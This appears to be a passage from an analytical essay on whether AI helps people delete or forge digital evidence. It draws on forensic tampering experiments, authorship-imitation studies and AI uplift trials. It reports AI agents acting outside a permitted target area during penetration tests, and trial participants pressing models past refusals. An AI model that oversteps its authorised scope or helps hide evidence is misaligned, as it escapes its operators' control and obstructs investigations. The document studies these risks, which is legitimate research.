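Burke and Craiger add that evidence that someone deliberately deleted data at a certain time can help establish intent. An ordinary explanation for a missing file is harder to believe if its owner ran a wiping program an hour after hearing about an investigation. Using the program can also have legal consequences. In a March 2006 case that Garfinkel cites, a US appeals court revived a civil lawsuit that accused Jacob Citrin of using a secure file eraser on a computer he no longer had authority to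 use. The court held that this conduct, if proved, would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Horsman gives the example of people under supervision orders whose computers officials check from time to time. If an order forbids wiping, the mark the program leaves may be the main evidence of a breach.

*FAUST*, a study of steganography tools, reports that these message-hiding programs often leave files or settings behind after the user uninstalls them. An investigator can check for these quickly before beginning the much slower search of ordinary-looking files for hidden content.

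A mark left by wiping software proves less when innocent people use the same software. Schneier, in *Using a File Erasure Tool Considered Suspicious*, recommends regular erasure for privacy and notes that a person who does it routinely has an answer to the charge of hiding something. Horsman reports that the maker of one cleaning program claims more than 5 billion downloads. As an invented example, suppose an examiner would find a mark on the computers of 30% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones. The mark is then three times as likely if the suspect is guilty, which is fairly weak evidence. Suppose the mark also dates the wipe to the evening after the police first called, and that 15% of guilty suspects would have wiped their computers that evening but only 0.1% of innocent ones. A mark with that date is 150 times as likely if the suspect is guilty.

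If more people wiped data for innocent reasons, the marks of wiping would therefore be weaker evidence on their own, but this would do much less to explain suspicious timing. Novices may be especially likely to wipe at a suspicious time, since many will think about traces only once they are under suspicion. The conversation in which they asked a chatbot for help may be another trace.

### The arithmetic of many traces

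An invented example shows why small gaps in knowledge can matter so much. Suppose an act leaves 20 traces, the offender must remove all of them, and each removal succeeds or fails independently. If the chance of removing each trace is *r*, the chance of removing all 20 is *r*²⁰. This is about 1.15% when *r* = 0.80 and 35.8% when *r* = 0.95. A person who is fairly good at removing any single trace will therefore almost always fail overall, but a moderate improvement on each trace makes overall success about 31 times as likely.

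The example could support either view, depending on why removals fail. Let *k* be the chance that the offender knows about a trace, and *s* the chance that they remove it properly if they know about it, so that *r* = *k* × *s*. A novice with *k* = 0.84 and *s* = 0.95 has an *r* of about 0.80. If a chatbot teaches this person to operate the software perfectly, *s* rises to 1 and *r* to 0.84, but overall success rises only from 1% to 3%. If the chatbot instead tells them about every trace, *k* rises to 1 and *r* to 0.95, and overall success rises to 36%.

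So the arithmetic strongly favours the first view if chatbots supply correct knowledge of traces, and favours the second if they mostly explain how to run programs. This is based on the assumption that knowledge is scarcer than operating skill. If we swapped the numbers for the two, help with operating the software would matter more. The tests give some support to the assumption, since programs set to wipe a known file erased its contents, while programs that had to find the records themselves kept missing some.

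Independence is a much more doubtful assumption. Overwriting a whole disk removes many traces at once, so they survive or disappear together. If all 20 traces did so, an *r* of 0.80 would give an overall success rate of 80%, and raising *r* to 0.95 would add 15 percentage points instead of 35. At the other extreme, if everyone who attempts concealment missed exactly one trace, and each of the 20 was equally likely to be missed, any given trace would still have a 95% chance of removal, but nobody would succeed. We therefore can't infer much about overall success from the average success rate per trace unless we also know how the failures are distributed.

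Chatbots could make novices' failures more alike. Novices working alone will forget different traces. But if thousands of people ask the same model about the same kind of computer, and the usual answer leaves out one record, many of them will leave that record behind. Examiners would soon learn to look for it, much as they can use a tool mark to find what a particular program missed. A correct and complete answer would spread just as widely, so shared advice could greatly raise or lower the overall success rate.

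An offender also doesn't always need to remove every trace. An investigator may need several pieces of evidence before a case can go to court, and a stray file name may mean nothing without the file. If the offender can safely leave up to two of the 20 traces, overall success is 21% at *r* = 0.80 and 92% at *r* = 0.95. But an offender who wants nobody to notice anything has to remove the tool mark too. Suppose this person picks one of Horsman's eight programs at random and an examiner always notices a notable mark. Since seven of the eight left one, the 36% chance of success falls to about 4%.

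| Assumption about the 20 traces | Success at *r* = 0.80 | Success at *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All must go, and each removal is independent | 1% | 36% |
| All must go, and they survive or disappear together | 80% | 95% |
| All must go, but every person misses at least one | 0% | 0% |
| Two may survive, and each removal is independent | 21% | 92% |
| All must go, each removal is independent, and seven in eight programs leave a mark that gives the offender away | 0.1% | 4% |
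| All must go, each removal is independent, and the examiner finds half of what survives | 12% | 60% |

The example also treats all traces as equally hard to remove. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) proposes a framework for judging how well different traces resist deliberate manipulation. If 19 of the traces each have a 95% chance of removal but the last has only a 10% chance, overall success drops from 36% to about 4%. Even perfect advice on the 19 easier traces would raise it only to 10%.

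Control over the evidence seems to be one source of this difference. *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (Freiling and Hösch, 2018) tested forged evidence and found that consistent manipulation took more effort when people had less control over the evidence. Forging is harder than deleting in some respects, so the result may not fully apply to deletion. But it gives a reason to expect that the traces a person controls least will be the last they remove, however well they understand the rest.

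The last row of the table shows the main weakness of the tests as evidence for the second view. A surviving trace harms the offender only if somebody finds and understands it. Burke and Craiger knew which file they had erased, and Garfinkel and Malan had numbered theirs so they could recognise every fragment. An examiner with a backlog doesn't know what used to be on the disk and may stop looking after a day or two. If that examiner finds only half of the surviving traces, overall success at *r* = 0.80 rises from 1% to 12%, even though the offender knows no more than before.

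## Third view: the larger effect is on false evidence and skilled users

The first two views disagree about whether chatbots help people get rid of records, but an offender can also keep records and falsify them. On the third view, the word "mainly" makes the prediction wrong, because AI will help people who forge evidence or disguise authorship more than people who delete things, and will help experts more than novices. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them is quite different.

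### What the counts by technique measure

Of the 123 papers that Schneider and colleagues reviewed, 42 deal with falsifying or manipulating data, more than with any other technique. Data hiding is second with 29, and wiping has 19 and steganography 8. In the collection by Okoye and colleagues, data fabrication accounts for 146 of about 938 mentions of techniques, compared with 57 for file wiping. Of the fabrication mentions, 61.6% date from 2019 to 2024. Okoye and colleagues interpret this as a shift from erasing evidence to deceiving the investigator.

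The shift is smaller than it looks, because 102 of the 197 studies (52%) appeared in those six years, according to the review's yearly totals. A technique whose popularity never changed would also have about half its mentions in that period. Of the 90 recent mentions of fabrication, 53 are from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Mentions of file wiping peaked later, in 2023.

Researchers also study forgery for reasons that have little to do with how often offenders try it. Schneider and colleagues suggest that one is easy access to data from ordinary computers. Of their 123 papers, 87 are wholly or partly about countering anti-forensics, so a paper on detecting altered timestamps adds to the falsification count even if few offenders alter them. The 18 AI-driven studies in the collection by Okoye and colleagues all concern images, video or audio, so they provide little evidence about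 forging a door log.

A better argument for the third view comes from the catalogue of tools by Conlan and colleagues, which listed many tools for wiping data but almost none for fabricating it. If AI helps most where the least software existed before, it could make forgery easier to a greater degree than wiping.

### Why a false record can be better than a gap

If the employee deletes a line from the door log, the gap may make an examiner look harder, whereas a false entry showing that a colleague registered the card gives the examiner an answer and may end the search. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022), in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, treated wholesale deletion as a failure because it raises suspicion. An empty history looks suspicious in a browser known to have been used, and a wiped disk looks even more suspicious.

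A false record can also change what the true ones mean. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) uses a scenario in which a person receives an email containing an unfamiliar word, learns from a second email that the word refers to illegal material, and then searches for it and downloads pictures. If the second email appeared to have arrived after the downloads, the person would seem not to have known what they were looking for, and the evidence of intent would be lost even though no record was missing.

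Sometimes a gap in the record reveals the crime. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) lists four murders in which the killer sent messages as the victim. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie in 2012 and wrote emails to her family and friends in her name for almost three years. Deleting her old emails would not have helped him, because the absence of new ones would have raised the alarm.

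But forgery carries a risk that deletion doesn't, because an examiner can check a false record against every other record. If they conflict, the forgery is itself evidence of guilt.

Easier forgery may benefit some offenders who forge nothing. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues quote Casey, who writes in a textbook that lawyers in several cases argued that digital evidence was untrustworthy simply because someone could in theory have altered it. This argument will sound more plausible as forgery becomes easier, and a defendant needs no technical skill to use it.

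### Experiments on tampering with digital evidence

Successful forgeries, like successful deletions, rarely show up in case files. *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments*, a talk published by Forensic Focus, gives this as the reason a research team at the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg ran seven experiments. The speaker, a member of the team, had worked on a German case in which people falsified text messages and emails to mislead the police.

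In each experiment, graduate students received a copy of a computer's disk or working memory and altered it to support a false conclusion. The researchers then mixed the forgeries with genuine copies, and students or professionals tried to tell them apart. Freiling and Hösch ran the first two experiments, in which students planted evidence of a visit to a website. In *Tampering with Digital Evidence is Hard* (Schneider, Wolf and Freiling, 2020), students planted traces of a network connection in a copy of working memory. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues instead asked students to remove the traces of a website visit without anyone noticing.

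| Task | Who examined the copies | Forgeries caught | Genuine copies wrongly called forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a website visit, with full control of the disk | 11 students | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Plant a website visit, using only a program run on the machine | 6 students | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Plant a network connection in memory | 22 students | 8 of 10 | 0 of 12 |
| The same, as a timed competition | 5 professional teams | 75 of 91 | 8 of 92 |
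| Remove a website visit | 22 students | 20 of 31 | 0 of 12 |
| Remove a website visit, with clearer instructions | 21 students | 19 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| The same, as a timed competition | 14 professional teams | 34 of 54 | 17 of 47 |

Forging the evidence was slow. Thirteen students took an average of 8.9 hours to plant the website visit, and 23 students took an average of about 15.5 hours to plant the network connection. The slowest student took 38 hours. Nearly all of the students had already taken a course in digital forensics, and they could change any part of the copy with any software they liked.

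These results don't favour the third view. Across all the experiments, examiners caught 91 of 109 planted records (83%) but only 73 of 106 removals (69%). But the comparison is rough. The competition teams saw many of the same forgeries, and some guessed as time ran out. In the removal competition they flagged 63% of the forgeries but also 36% of the genuine copies, so their verdicts were unreliable. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues also consider their student experiments flawed, because the instructions were ambiguous in the first and the students' skill and motivation varied too much in the second. At most, the experiments suggest that planting evidence is no easier than removing it.

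Schneider, Düsel and colleagues came to think that inconsistencies are much more likely to give forgers away when the tampering involves metadata as well as content. Writing a false email is easier than making the computer's other records consistent with its arrival.

It is hard to judge how far the detection rates apply outside the laboratory. In a talk that Forensic Focus published as *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, Hösch said the students knew that about half the copies would be forgeries. An ordinary examiner has much less reason to be suspicious and would probably catch fewer. But few real offenders have days of undisturbed access to a computer that isn't running, and the examiners in these experiments couldn't ask a website or an email provider for its records.

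Even a forgery that fails may use up an examiner's time. In the first experiment, students took an average of 680 minutes to identify a forgery and 386 to clear a genuine copy. In the memory experiment, forgeries took less time than genuine copies, at 375 minutes against 426. Examiners can also suspect genuine evidence. The student who wrongly called an original forged had searched for a long time and found a log entry that the researchers couldn't explain either. Hösch commented that anyone who searches long enough will find something odd.

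### Did expertise predict success?

If experts are the ones who benefit, the better-trained students should have produced the better forgeries, but there is little evidence that they did. In the memory experiment, the two students who fooled their examiners had no more experience of memory analysis than the others, but they had spent more time. Their examiners may have mattered as much, since one was the only student who hadn't taken the introductory course and the other spent just an hour on the analysis. In the first removal experiment, students with better grades and higher motivation succeeded more often, but its instructions were ambiguous.

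*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering* looked more closely at how people learn to falsify timestamps. In autumn 2023, ten master's students in computer science had two weeks to reverse the apparent order of two events on a running computer. Four knew little at first about the records Windows keeps, but three of them caught up with the rest by reading, testing things on the machine and asking AI systems questions. This is some evidence that motivated novices can learn about traces fairly quickly, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed. The students reported their own knowledge, and the study didn't test whether examiners could spot the forgeries.

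Knowledge also wasn't enough. One student accidentally gave every timestamp the same value, and another overwrote far more of the disk than intended. A third described the work as a "chain of issues", in which each correction produced new traces. One gave up on those new traces because removing them seemed practically impossible. Several worried about copies on a mail server they couldn't reach. The study also notes that in a 2020 dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart, even tampering by a state had left traces.

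None of these experiments compared experts with ordinary people. Almost everyone who forged anything was a computer science student with some forensic training, so the differences in expertise were small and might well have had little effect even if expertise matters a great deal. These trained participants needed an average of nine hours to fake one website visit, and an untrained person would presumably need longer or give up.

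### Writing as someone else

Messages carry a different kind of evidence. People differ in their choice of words, punctuation and phrasing, and forensic linguists use these habits to judge who wrote a disputed text. Jamie Starbuck noticed that his wife often used semicolons, and he copied the habit when he wrote as her, but the linguists on the case saw that she had used them for a different grammatical purpose.

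A writer who wants to mislead a linguist can either hide their own style or imitate someone else's. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, reviews recent research on both and concludes that language models make it substantially easier to manipulate style. In one set of experiments Mikros cites, having a model rewrite a text made authorship verification systems much less accurate. Imitations of particular authors were still statistically distinguishable from those authors' own writing, although the gap seemed to be narrowing with newer models.

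Zeng and Nini tested imitation under conditions closer to a criminal case. They gave GPT-4o samples of a real person's writing and asked it to rewrite another text in that person's style. The samples were emails by 76 people, text messages and chats by 46, and tweets by 60. The requests ranged from a single sentence that an unskilled person might write to more elaborate instructions. Zeng and Nini then used six verification methods to judge whether the supposed author had written the result.

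GPT-4o's imitations failed to get past the established methods. Some methods rejected them even more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it imitated. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Zeng and Nini describe what they tested as entry-level impersonation. They didn't test models specially trained on one person's writing, which require more data and skill.

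So hiding a style, which resembles deletion, seems to be easier for a beginner, while imitating a particular person, which resembles forgery, remains difficult. This is the opposite of what the third view predicts. An imitation doesn't need to fool a linguist to be useful, though. Starbuck's emails failed under expert analysis, but for years the people who received them had no reason to request it.

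Investigators can use the same models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the writer of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Rewriting the text with AI only partly prevented identification.

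This method works for people whose writing was probably in the model's training data. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, failed to identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. The method therefore poses little risk to an office employee who has published nothing, but more to a regular on a hacking forum, who may have written thousands of posts. In an ordinary investigation, though, the police often have a suspect and samples of that person's writing, which makes their task much easier than identifying an author without a suspect.

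AI-written text can also carry recognisable signs of its origin, like a tool mark. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. If a message supposedly from a missing person reads like the work of a model, the family or the police may become suspicious. But the documents in those tests averaged about 750 words, and Mikros reports that detection works poorly on short passages. Signs of AI writing will also become weaker evidence as more people use AI to write their ordinary messages.

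### Do experts gain more from the same advice?

On this view, experts gain more from chatbots because chatbots make errors. An expert can describe the machine correctly, notice that an answer is wrong and test it before relying on it, while a novice has to take it on trust. Forum members studied by Hughes and colleagues said this about programming with AI, and there is no obvious reason why forgery should be different.

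An invented example shows when the argument holds. Suppose a task has 20 steps that succeed or fail independently, and all of them must succeed. Without help, a novice gets each step right 60% of the time and an expert 93%. With a chatbot, both follow its answers, but the novice corrects one wrong answer in ten and the expert corrects eight in ten. If the chatbot is right with probability *q* and the user corrects a share *v* of its errors, each step succeeds with probability *q* + (1 − *q*) × *v*.

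| | No chatbot | Chatbot right 90% of the time | Chatbot right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice completes the task | under 0.01% | 15% | 83% |
| Expert completes the task | 23% | 67% | 96% |

When the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the expert gains 43 percentage points and the novice 15. When it is right 99% of the time, the novice gains 83 points and the expert 73. Checking answers helps only when some are wrong, so the expert's advantage should shrink as models improve. The example leaves out mistakes in carrying out the advice. Better answers wouldn't prevent these mistakes, which would probably hurt novices more.

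The total effect also depends on how many novices and experts there are. Suppose 950 novices and 50 experts attempt the task, and the chatbot is right 90% of the time. The novices achieve about 144 additional successes and the experts about 22, even though each expert gains nearly three times as much. The original prediction could therefore be right about the total effect even if the third view is right about individuals. Someone who cares most about serious crime might still worry more about the experts' 22 additional successes, if experts tend to commit more damaging offences.

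The claim about forgery has a similar problem. If AI lets an untrained person produce a convincing photograph or letter, it has lowered a skill barrier, which is the core of the original prediction. Only the list of tasks in that prediction would need to change. And as forgery gets easier for beginners, it becomes harder to argue that experts benefit most.

Both parts of the third view can be true if they apply to different forgeries. A model can produce a complete photograph or letter for someone with no training, and these don't always have to match other records. A false entry in a computer's records has to agree with everything around it, and the students with forensic training spent many hours on that task and usually failed. A beginner's best chance is therefore a forgery that nobody compares with the device it supposedly came from. A fake screenshot might persuade an employer, but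 an examiner who asks for the phone will look for the messages on it.

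## Does AI assistance give unskilled people the missing knowledge?

One view is that a chatbot can tell untrained people which traces they have left, which is the knowledge they most lack. Another is that it mostly explains software they could already run. Researchers have measured how much AI helps people with hacking and biology, but the main trials don't test trace removal, so their results apply to concealment only by analogy.

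### A randomised trial of chatbots and hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a set of cybersecurity challenges, half with access to AI tools and half without. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, so the researchers could compare the effect of AI access at different skill levels.

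The challenges included three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster.

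The differences in speed and most of the differences in completion weren't statistically significant, so chance could explain them. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the participants had split evenly into two levels of skill, each group would have had about 39 people, and a rise from 20% to 38%, for example, would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gave people some basic skills or enough motivation to continue. If the same happened with concealment, more people would try to remove traces (*a* would rise), but it is less clear that more of them would succeed (*p*).

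Refusals probably reduced the effect. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that such restrictions will fail in the long term because people will share unrestricted models that run on their own computers. Refusals may matter even less for concealment, since a request for help clearing a laptop usually sounds innocent.

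The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. None of these areas is about avoiding detection. A participant could presumably complete a chain and leave a full record of the attack.

### What changed when agents did the work

RAND's findings on attacks were soon out of date. Participants using the chatbots of 2025 had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that runs commands on the user's computer, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

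The later study used newer models, and its agent did the work itself, so nobody had to describe the problem to a chatbot, understand its answer and type in the commands. The comparison doesn't show how much each change mattered, but another study suggests that taking the novice out of the process matters a lot.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, observed 41 people at a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest, where players analyse or break into specially prepared systems to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The researchers studied 2,299 of the messages exchanged between the players and an AI assistant. Often the obstacle was that players wrote poor instructions or left out details the model needed, rather than the model's reasoning. The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges. The best agent scored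 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points at a cost of about $96, which would have put it second among the human teams.

Agents have since become much better at attacks. The UK institute AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security than an earlier one, and its designers had not planted a way in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse for the test.

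A model can get better at attacking without getting equally better at staying hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, scored the two separately. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks on average, up from 94% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. On evasion, which in computer security usually means getting past defences unnoticed, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the earlier model 51%.

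These evasion scores bear more directly on concealment than any of the RAND results. The comparison covers only two models, though, and a 52% success rate could already be useful to an attacker. Evading a defence during an attack also differs from removing records afterwards. Sperisen and colleagues used passive targets and call for tests with defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

### Do weak or strong users gain more?

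"Script kiddies" is slang for beginners who attack computers with other people's programs. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues measured how much such beginners would be helped by code from mid-2025 models. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, working with either AI-generated code or the internet alone. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

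A second analysis, which pooled the results task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would outperform one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result wasn't significant. With only eight tasks, the analysis had little power to detect a modest effect.

Among participants who worked in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This supports the first view, but some of the gain may be due to chance if the researchers ranked people by their unassisted scores, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

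In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, experienced players got more from the assistant because they gave it more technical detail, while novices' vague requests often led to errors. Some people who knew little or nothing about hacking still used the assistant to learn the missing concepts and solved challenges they couldn't otherwise have attempted. People with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience also achieved competitive scores. The study measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so everyday chatbot use may not give the same advantage.

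There is less evidence from individual learners. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one undergraduate for almost a year and compared the student's results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same challenges. The student, one of the two researchers, found that an AI agent made it easier to get started by giving an overview and some structure. But the student had about six years of vocational experience with computer systems, far more than the office employee who wants to hide a door-log entry.

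The largest data set comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 1,078 teams in a three-day contest in November 2025. Of these, 120 used AI agents under human supervision and 958 did not use AI. The company compared teams of similar rank:

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
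|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Elite teams gained the most speed from AI, while the advantage in the share of challenges solved was largest across all teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. For concealment, the solve rate is usually more relevant than speed, because someone with a weekend to clear a laptop mainly needs to remove the right records. Speed would matter if the police were on their way.

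These teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so the teams that connected one may already have been more skilled or more motivated. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in a later contest, agent accounts were more common near the top of the leaderboard. The agents may have improved those teams' results, or strong teams may have been more likely to use them. The elite figures could also rest on very few teams, since 5% of 120 is six.

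The advantage also varied by subject. It was greatest in secure coding, at 5.15 times the human solve rate, and smallest in forensics, at 1.68 times. In forensics challenges, players have to find and interpret traces, so these challenges are the contest's closest test of knowledge about traces. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether the advantage was small because the agents of 2025 knew less about traces than about code or because human teams were already good at forensics.

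Overall, these studies give little support to the third view's claim that experts gain more from the same advice. The results favour novices on task completion, and experts on speed and the quality of their requests. But most of the "novices" had chosen to enter a hacking contest or volunteered for a technical study, so they might well have been more capable than an ordinary person hiding an offence.

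### Knowing the answer and doing the work

Two biology trials suggest that AI may help much more with answering questions than with a long practical task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did even better on their own, as agents did in the hacking contest.

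In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Of those given AI, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that wasn't significant (*P* = 0.759). But the AI group got further on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

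Removing traces partly resembles the tasks in both trials. Listing the records that an action leaves on a particular computer means answering a question, and the first trial suggests that chatbots could help a lot with this. Removing all of those records without a mistake is a long practical task, though it needs no manual dexterity. Partial progress may also be less useful than in a laboratory, because someone who removes only half the records may leave enough evidence for a conviction and add marks from the removal tools.

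A lack of practical skill seems to explain only part of the poor laboratory results. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the DNA assembly task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI-assisted participants who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

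The models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 2025 result therefore doesn't establish a permanent limit on what novices can do with AI. It does show that wrong advice can go uncorrected for weeks, even when people can try as often as they like.

### When nobody says the advice was wrong

Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out quickly whether a step has worked, because they either get access or they don't. In a capture-the-flag contest, finding the flag proves success. Tang and colleagues saw weaker players use "answer shopping", repeating the same request to the assistant in the hope of a better answer. This can be reasonable when a player can test each answer. A person hiding evidence can also ask again, but has no equivalent proof that an answer was right, and may learn of a mistake only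 when they are arrested.

A simple model shows how much being able to recognise failure could matter. Suppose a task has ten necessary steps, and the chatbot's advice on each is right with probability *q*. A user who can recognise a failure and ask for new advice, making up to *n* attempts in total at each step, gets a step right with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. An intruder might get three attempts at each step, but a person hiding evidence gets only one because they can't tell that a step has failed.

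| Chance that each piece of advice is right | Intruder completes all ten steps | Person hiding evidence completes all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76% | 3% |
| 90% | 99% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

If advice is right 70% of the time, the intruder usually succeeds and the person hiding evidence almost never does. A hacking trial could therefore show that a chatbot helps a lot, even if the same chatbot would be nearly useless for concealment. If advice is right 99% of the time, most of the difference in success rates disappears. Feedback matters because advice is sometimes wrong, so this argument weakens as models improve.

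The model probably exaggerates the intruder's advantage. It treats each new answer as independent of the last, but a chatbot that is wrong once may well repeat the mistake. The laboratory participants also had feedback, since a failed experiment produced no usable DNA, but they couldn't see from this which decision had been wrong, which is the most useful thing to learn from a failure.

Avoiding arrest is also poor feedback on whether a method works. Suppose someone gives their method of removing evidence a 50% chance of working. If it doesn't work, an examiner who looks at the computer will catch them, but only one such computer in ten is examined. After a year without an arrest, the person should raise their estimate only to about 53%, because they would probably have escaped anyway. Many people would become much more confident than that, and might use the same faulty method again.

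A supporter of the first view can reply that a chatbot gives novices the benefit of other people's feedback. Examiners and researchers have published for years on what concealment tools leave behind, and a model trained on this work may warn a novice about a mistake they would never have discovered themselves. The warning is only as good as the published work, which covers some systems much better than others and becomes outdated when software changes. But someone with an ordinary, well-studied computer could get far better advice than their own experience would give them.

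Hacking trials also leave out the intruder's problem of staying hidden. An intruder knows at once whether the break-in worked but, much like the office employee, doesn't know whether the system recorded it or a defender noticed. So the difference in feedback is between completing a task and hiding it, and hackers have to do both.

### An agent that can inspect the device

An agent with access to the computer can find out which system and programs are installed instead of relying on a novice's description. It can also run a step, check the result and try again. This provides much of the feedback that a person following written advice lacks, but only for the records the agent can identify.

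Checking its own work may not help an agent with records it doesn't know about, because a model that overlooked a record when planning may overlook it again when checking. The table includes a case where each step has a 90% chance of success. If half of the failures in that case are slips in carrying out the advice and half are gaps in the model's knowledge, an agent that catches every slip but fills none of the gaps raises the chance of success on each step to 95%, and the chance of completing all ten steps from 35% to 60%. An agent that could search a device as thoroughly as an examiner would also fill some of the gaps.

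Across RAND's two studies, the result went from eight hours without success to success in less than an hour, on tasks where an agent could test its own work. An agent can also partly test whether it has removed known records from a device, so novices with agents might improve quickly at that task. It is much harder to test, from the device alone, whether a suspicious examiner would accept what remains.

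Agents may also create more evidence. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Over eight hours, the testers with AI scored 66 on average and those without it scored 27. But the testers with AI took 505 actions against systems outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by the others.

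Four people accounted for 87% of those 505 actions, but 15 of the 20 testers with AI went out of bounds at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. Each such action could leave a record on a machine the tester had no reason to touch. The study didn't count traces, and an agent told to be discreet might behave differently. Still, the results give some reason to think that an agent might do more than the job requires and that a novice would struggle to notice.

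Reports of real attacks show something similar. Coker (2026), in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, quotes Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, who described AI-written malware that doesn't work and an AI-written attack on a web browser that was easy for defenders to spot. Larson concluded that AI is "only as good as its operator". But a security company mostly sees the attacks it detects, so if some criminals used AI to make their attacks much harder to detect, those attacks would be the most likely to be missing from Proofpoint's data.

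Sperisen and colleagues also observed one model continuing a different model's work on the same target, using its progress to save time and money. The first model had not removed what it left behind, although nobody seems to have asked it to. The researchers add that reusing work in this way could make it harder to tell who carried out an attack, so an agent that leaves traces might still confuse an investigation.

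### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test concealment directly without involving a real offence. They would give each participant a disposable computer containing an invented case, such as an employee registering a friend's door card, and ask them to keep an examiner from finding out what had happened. The computer would hold only fictitious data and have no connection to any real system.

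A review on PREreview, a site for open peer review, describes a position paper that proposes comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI, using safe substitutes for harmful tasks. The same design would work here. Researchers would randomly give untrained participants web search, a chatbot or an agent, and would also run the agent alone with a short standard instruction. Adding participants with forensic training would show whether experts gain more. To test whether AI "mainly" helps with removal, some people in each group would have to create a false record instead of removing traces.

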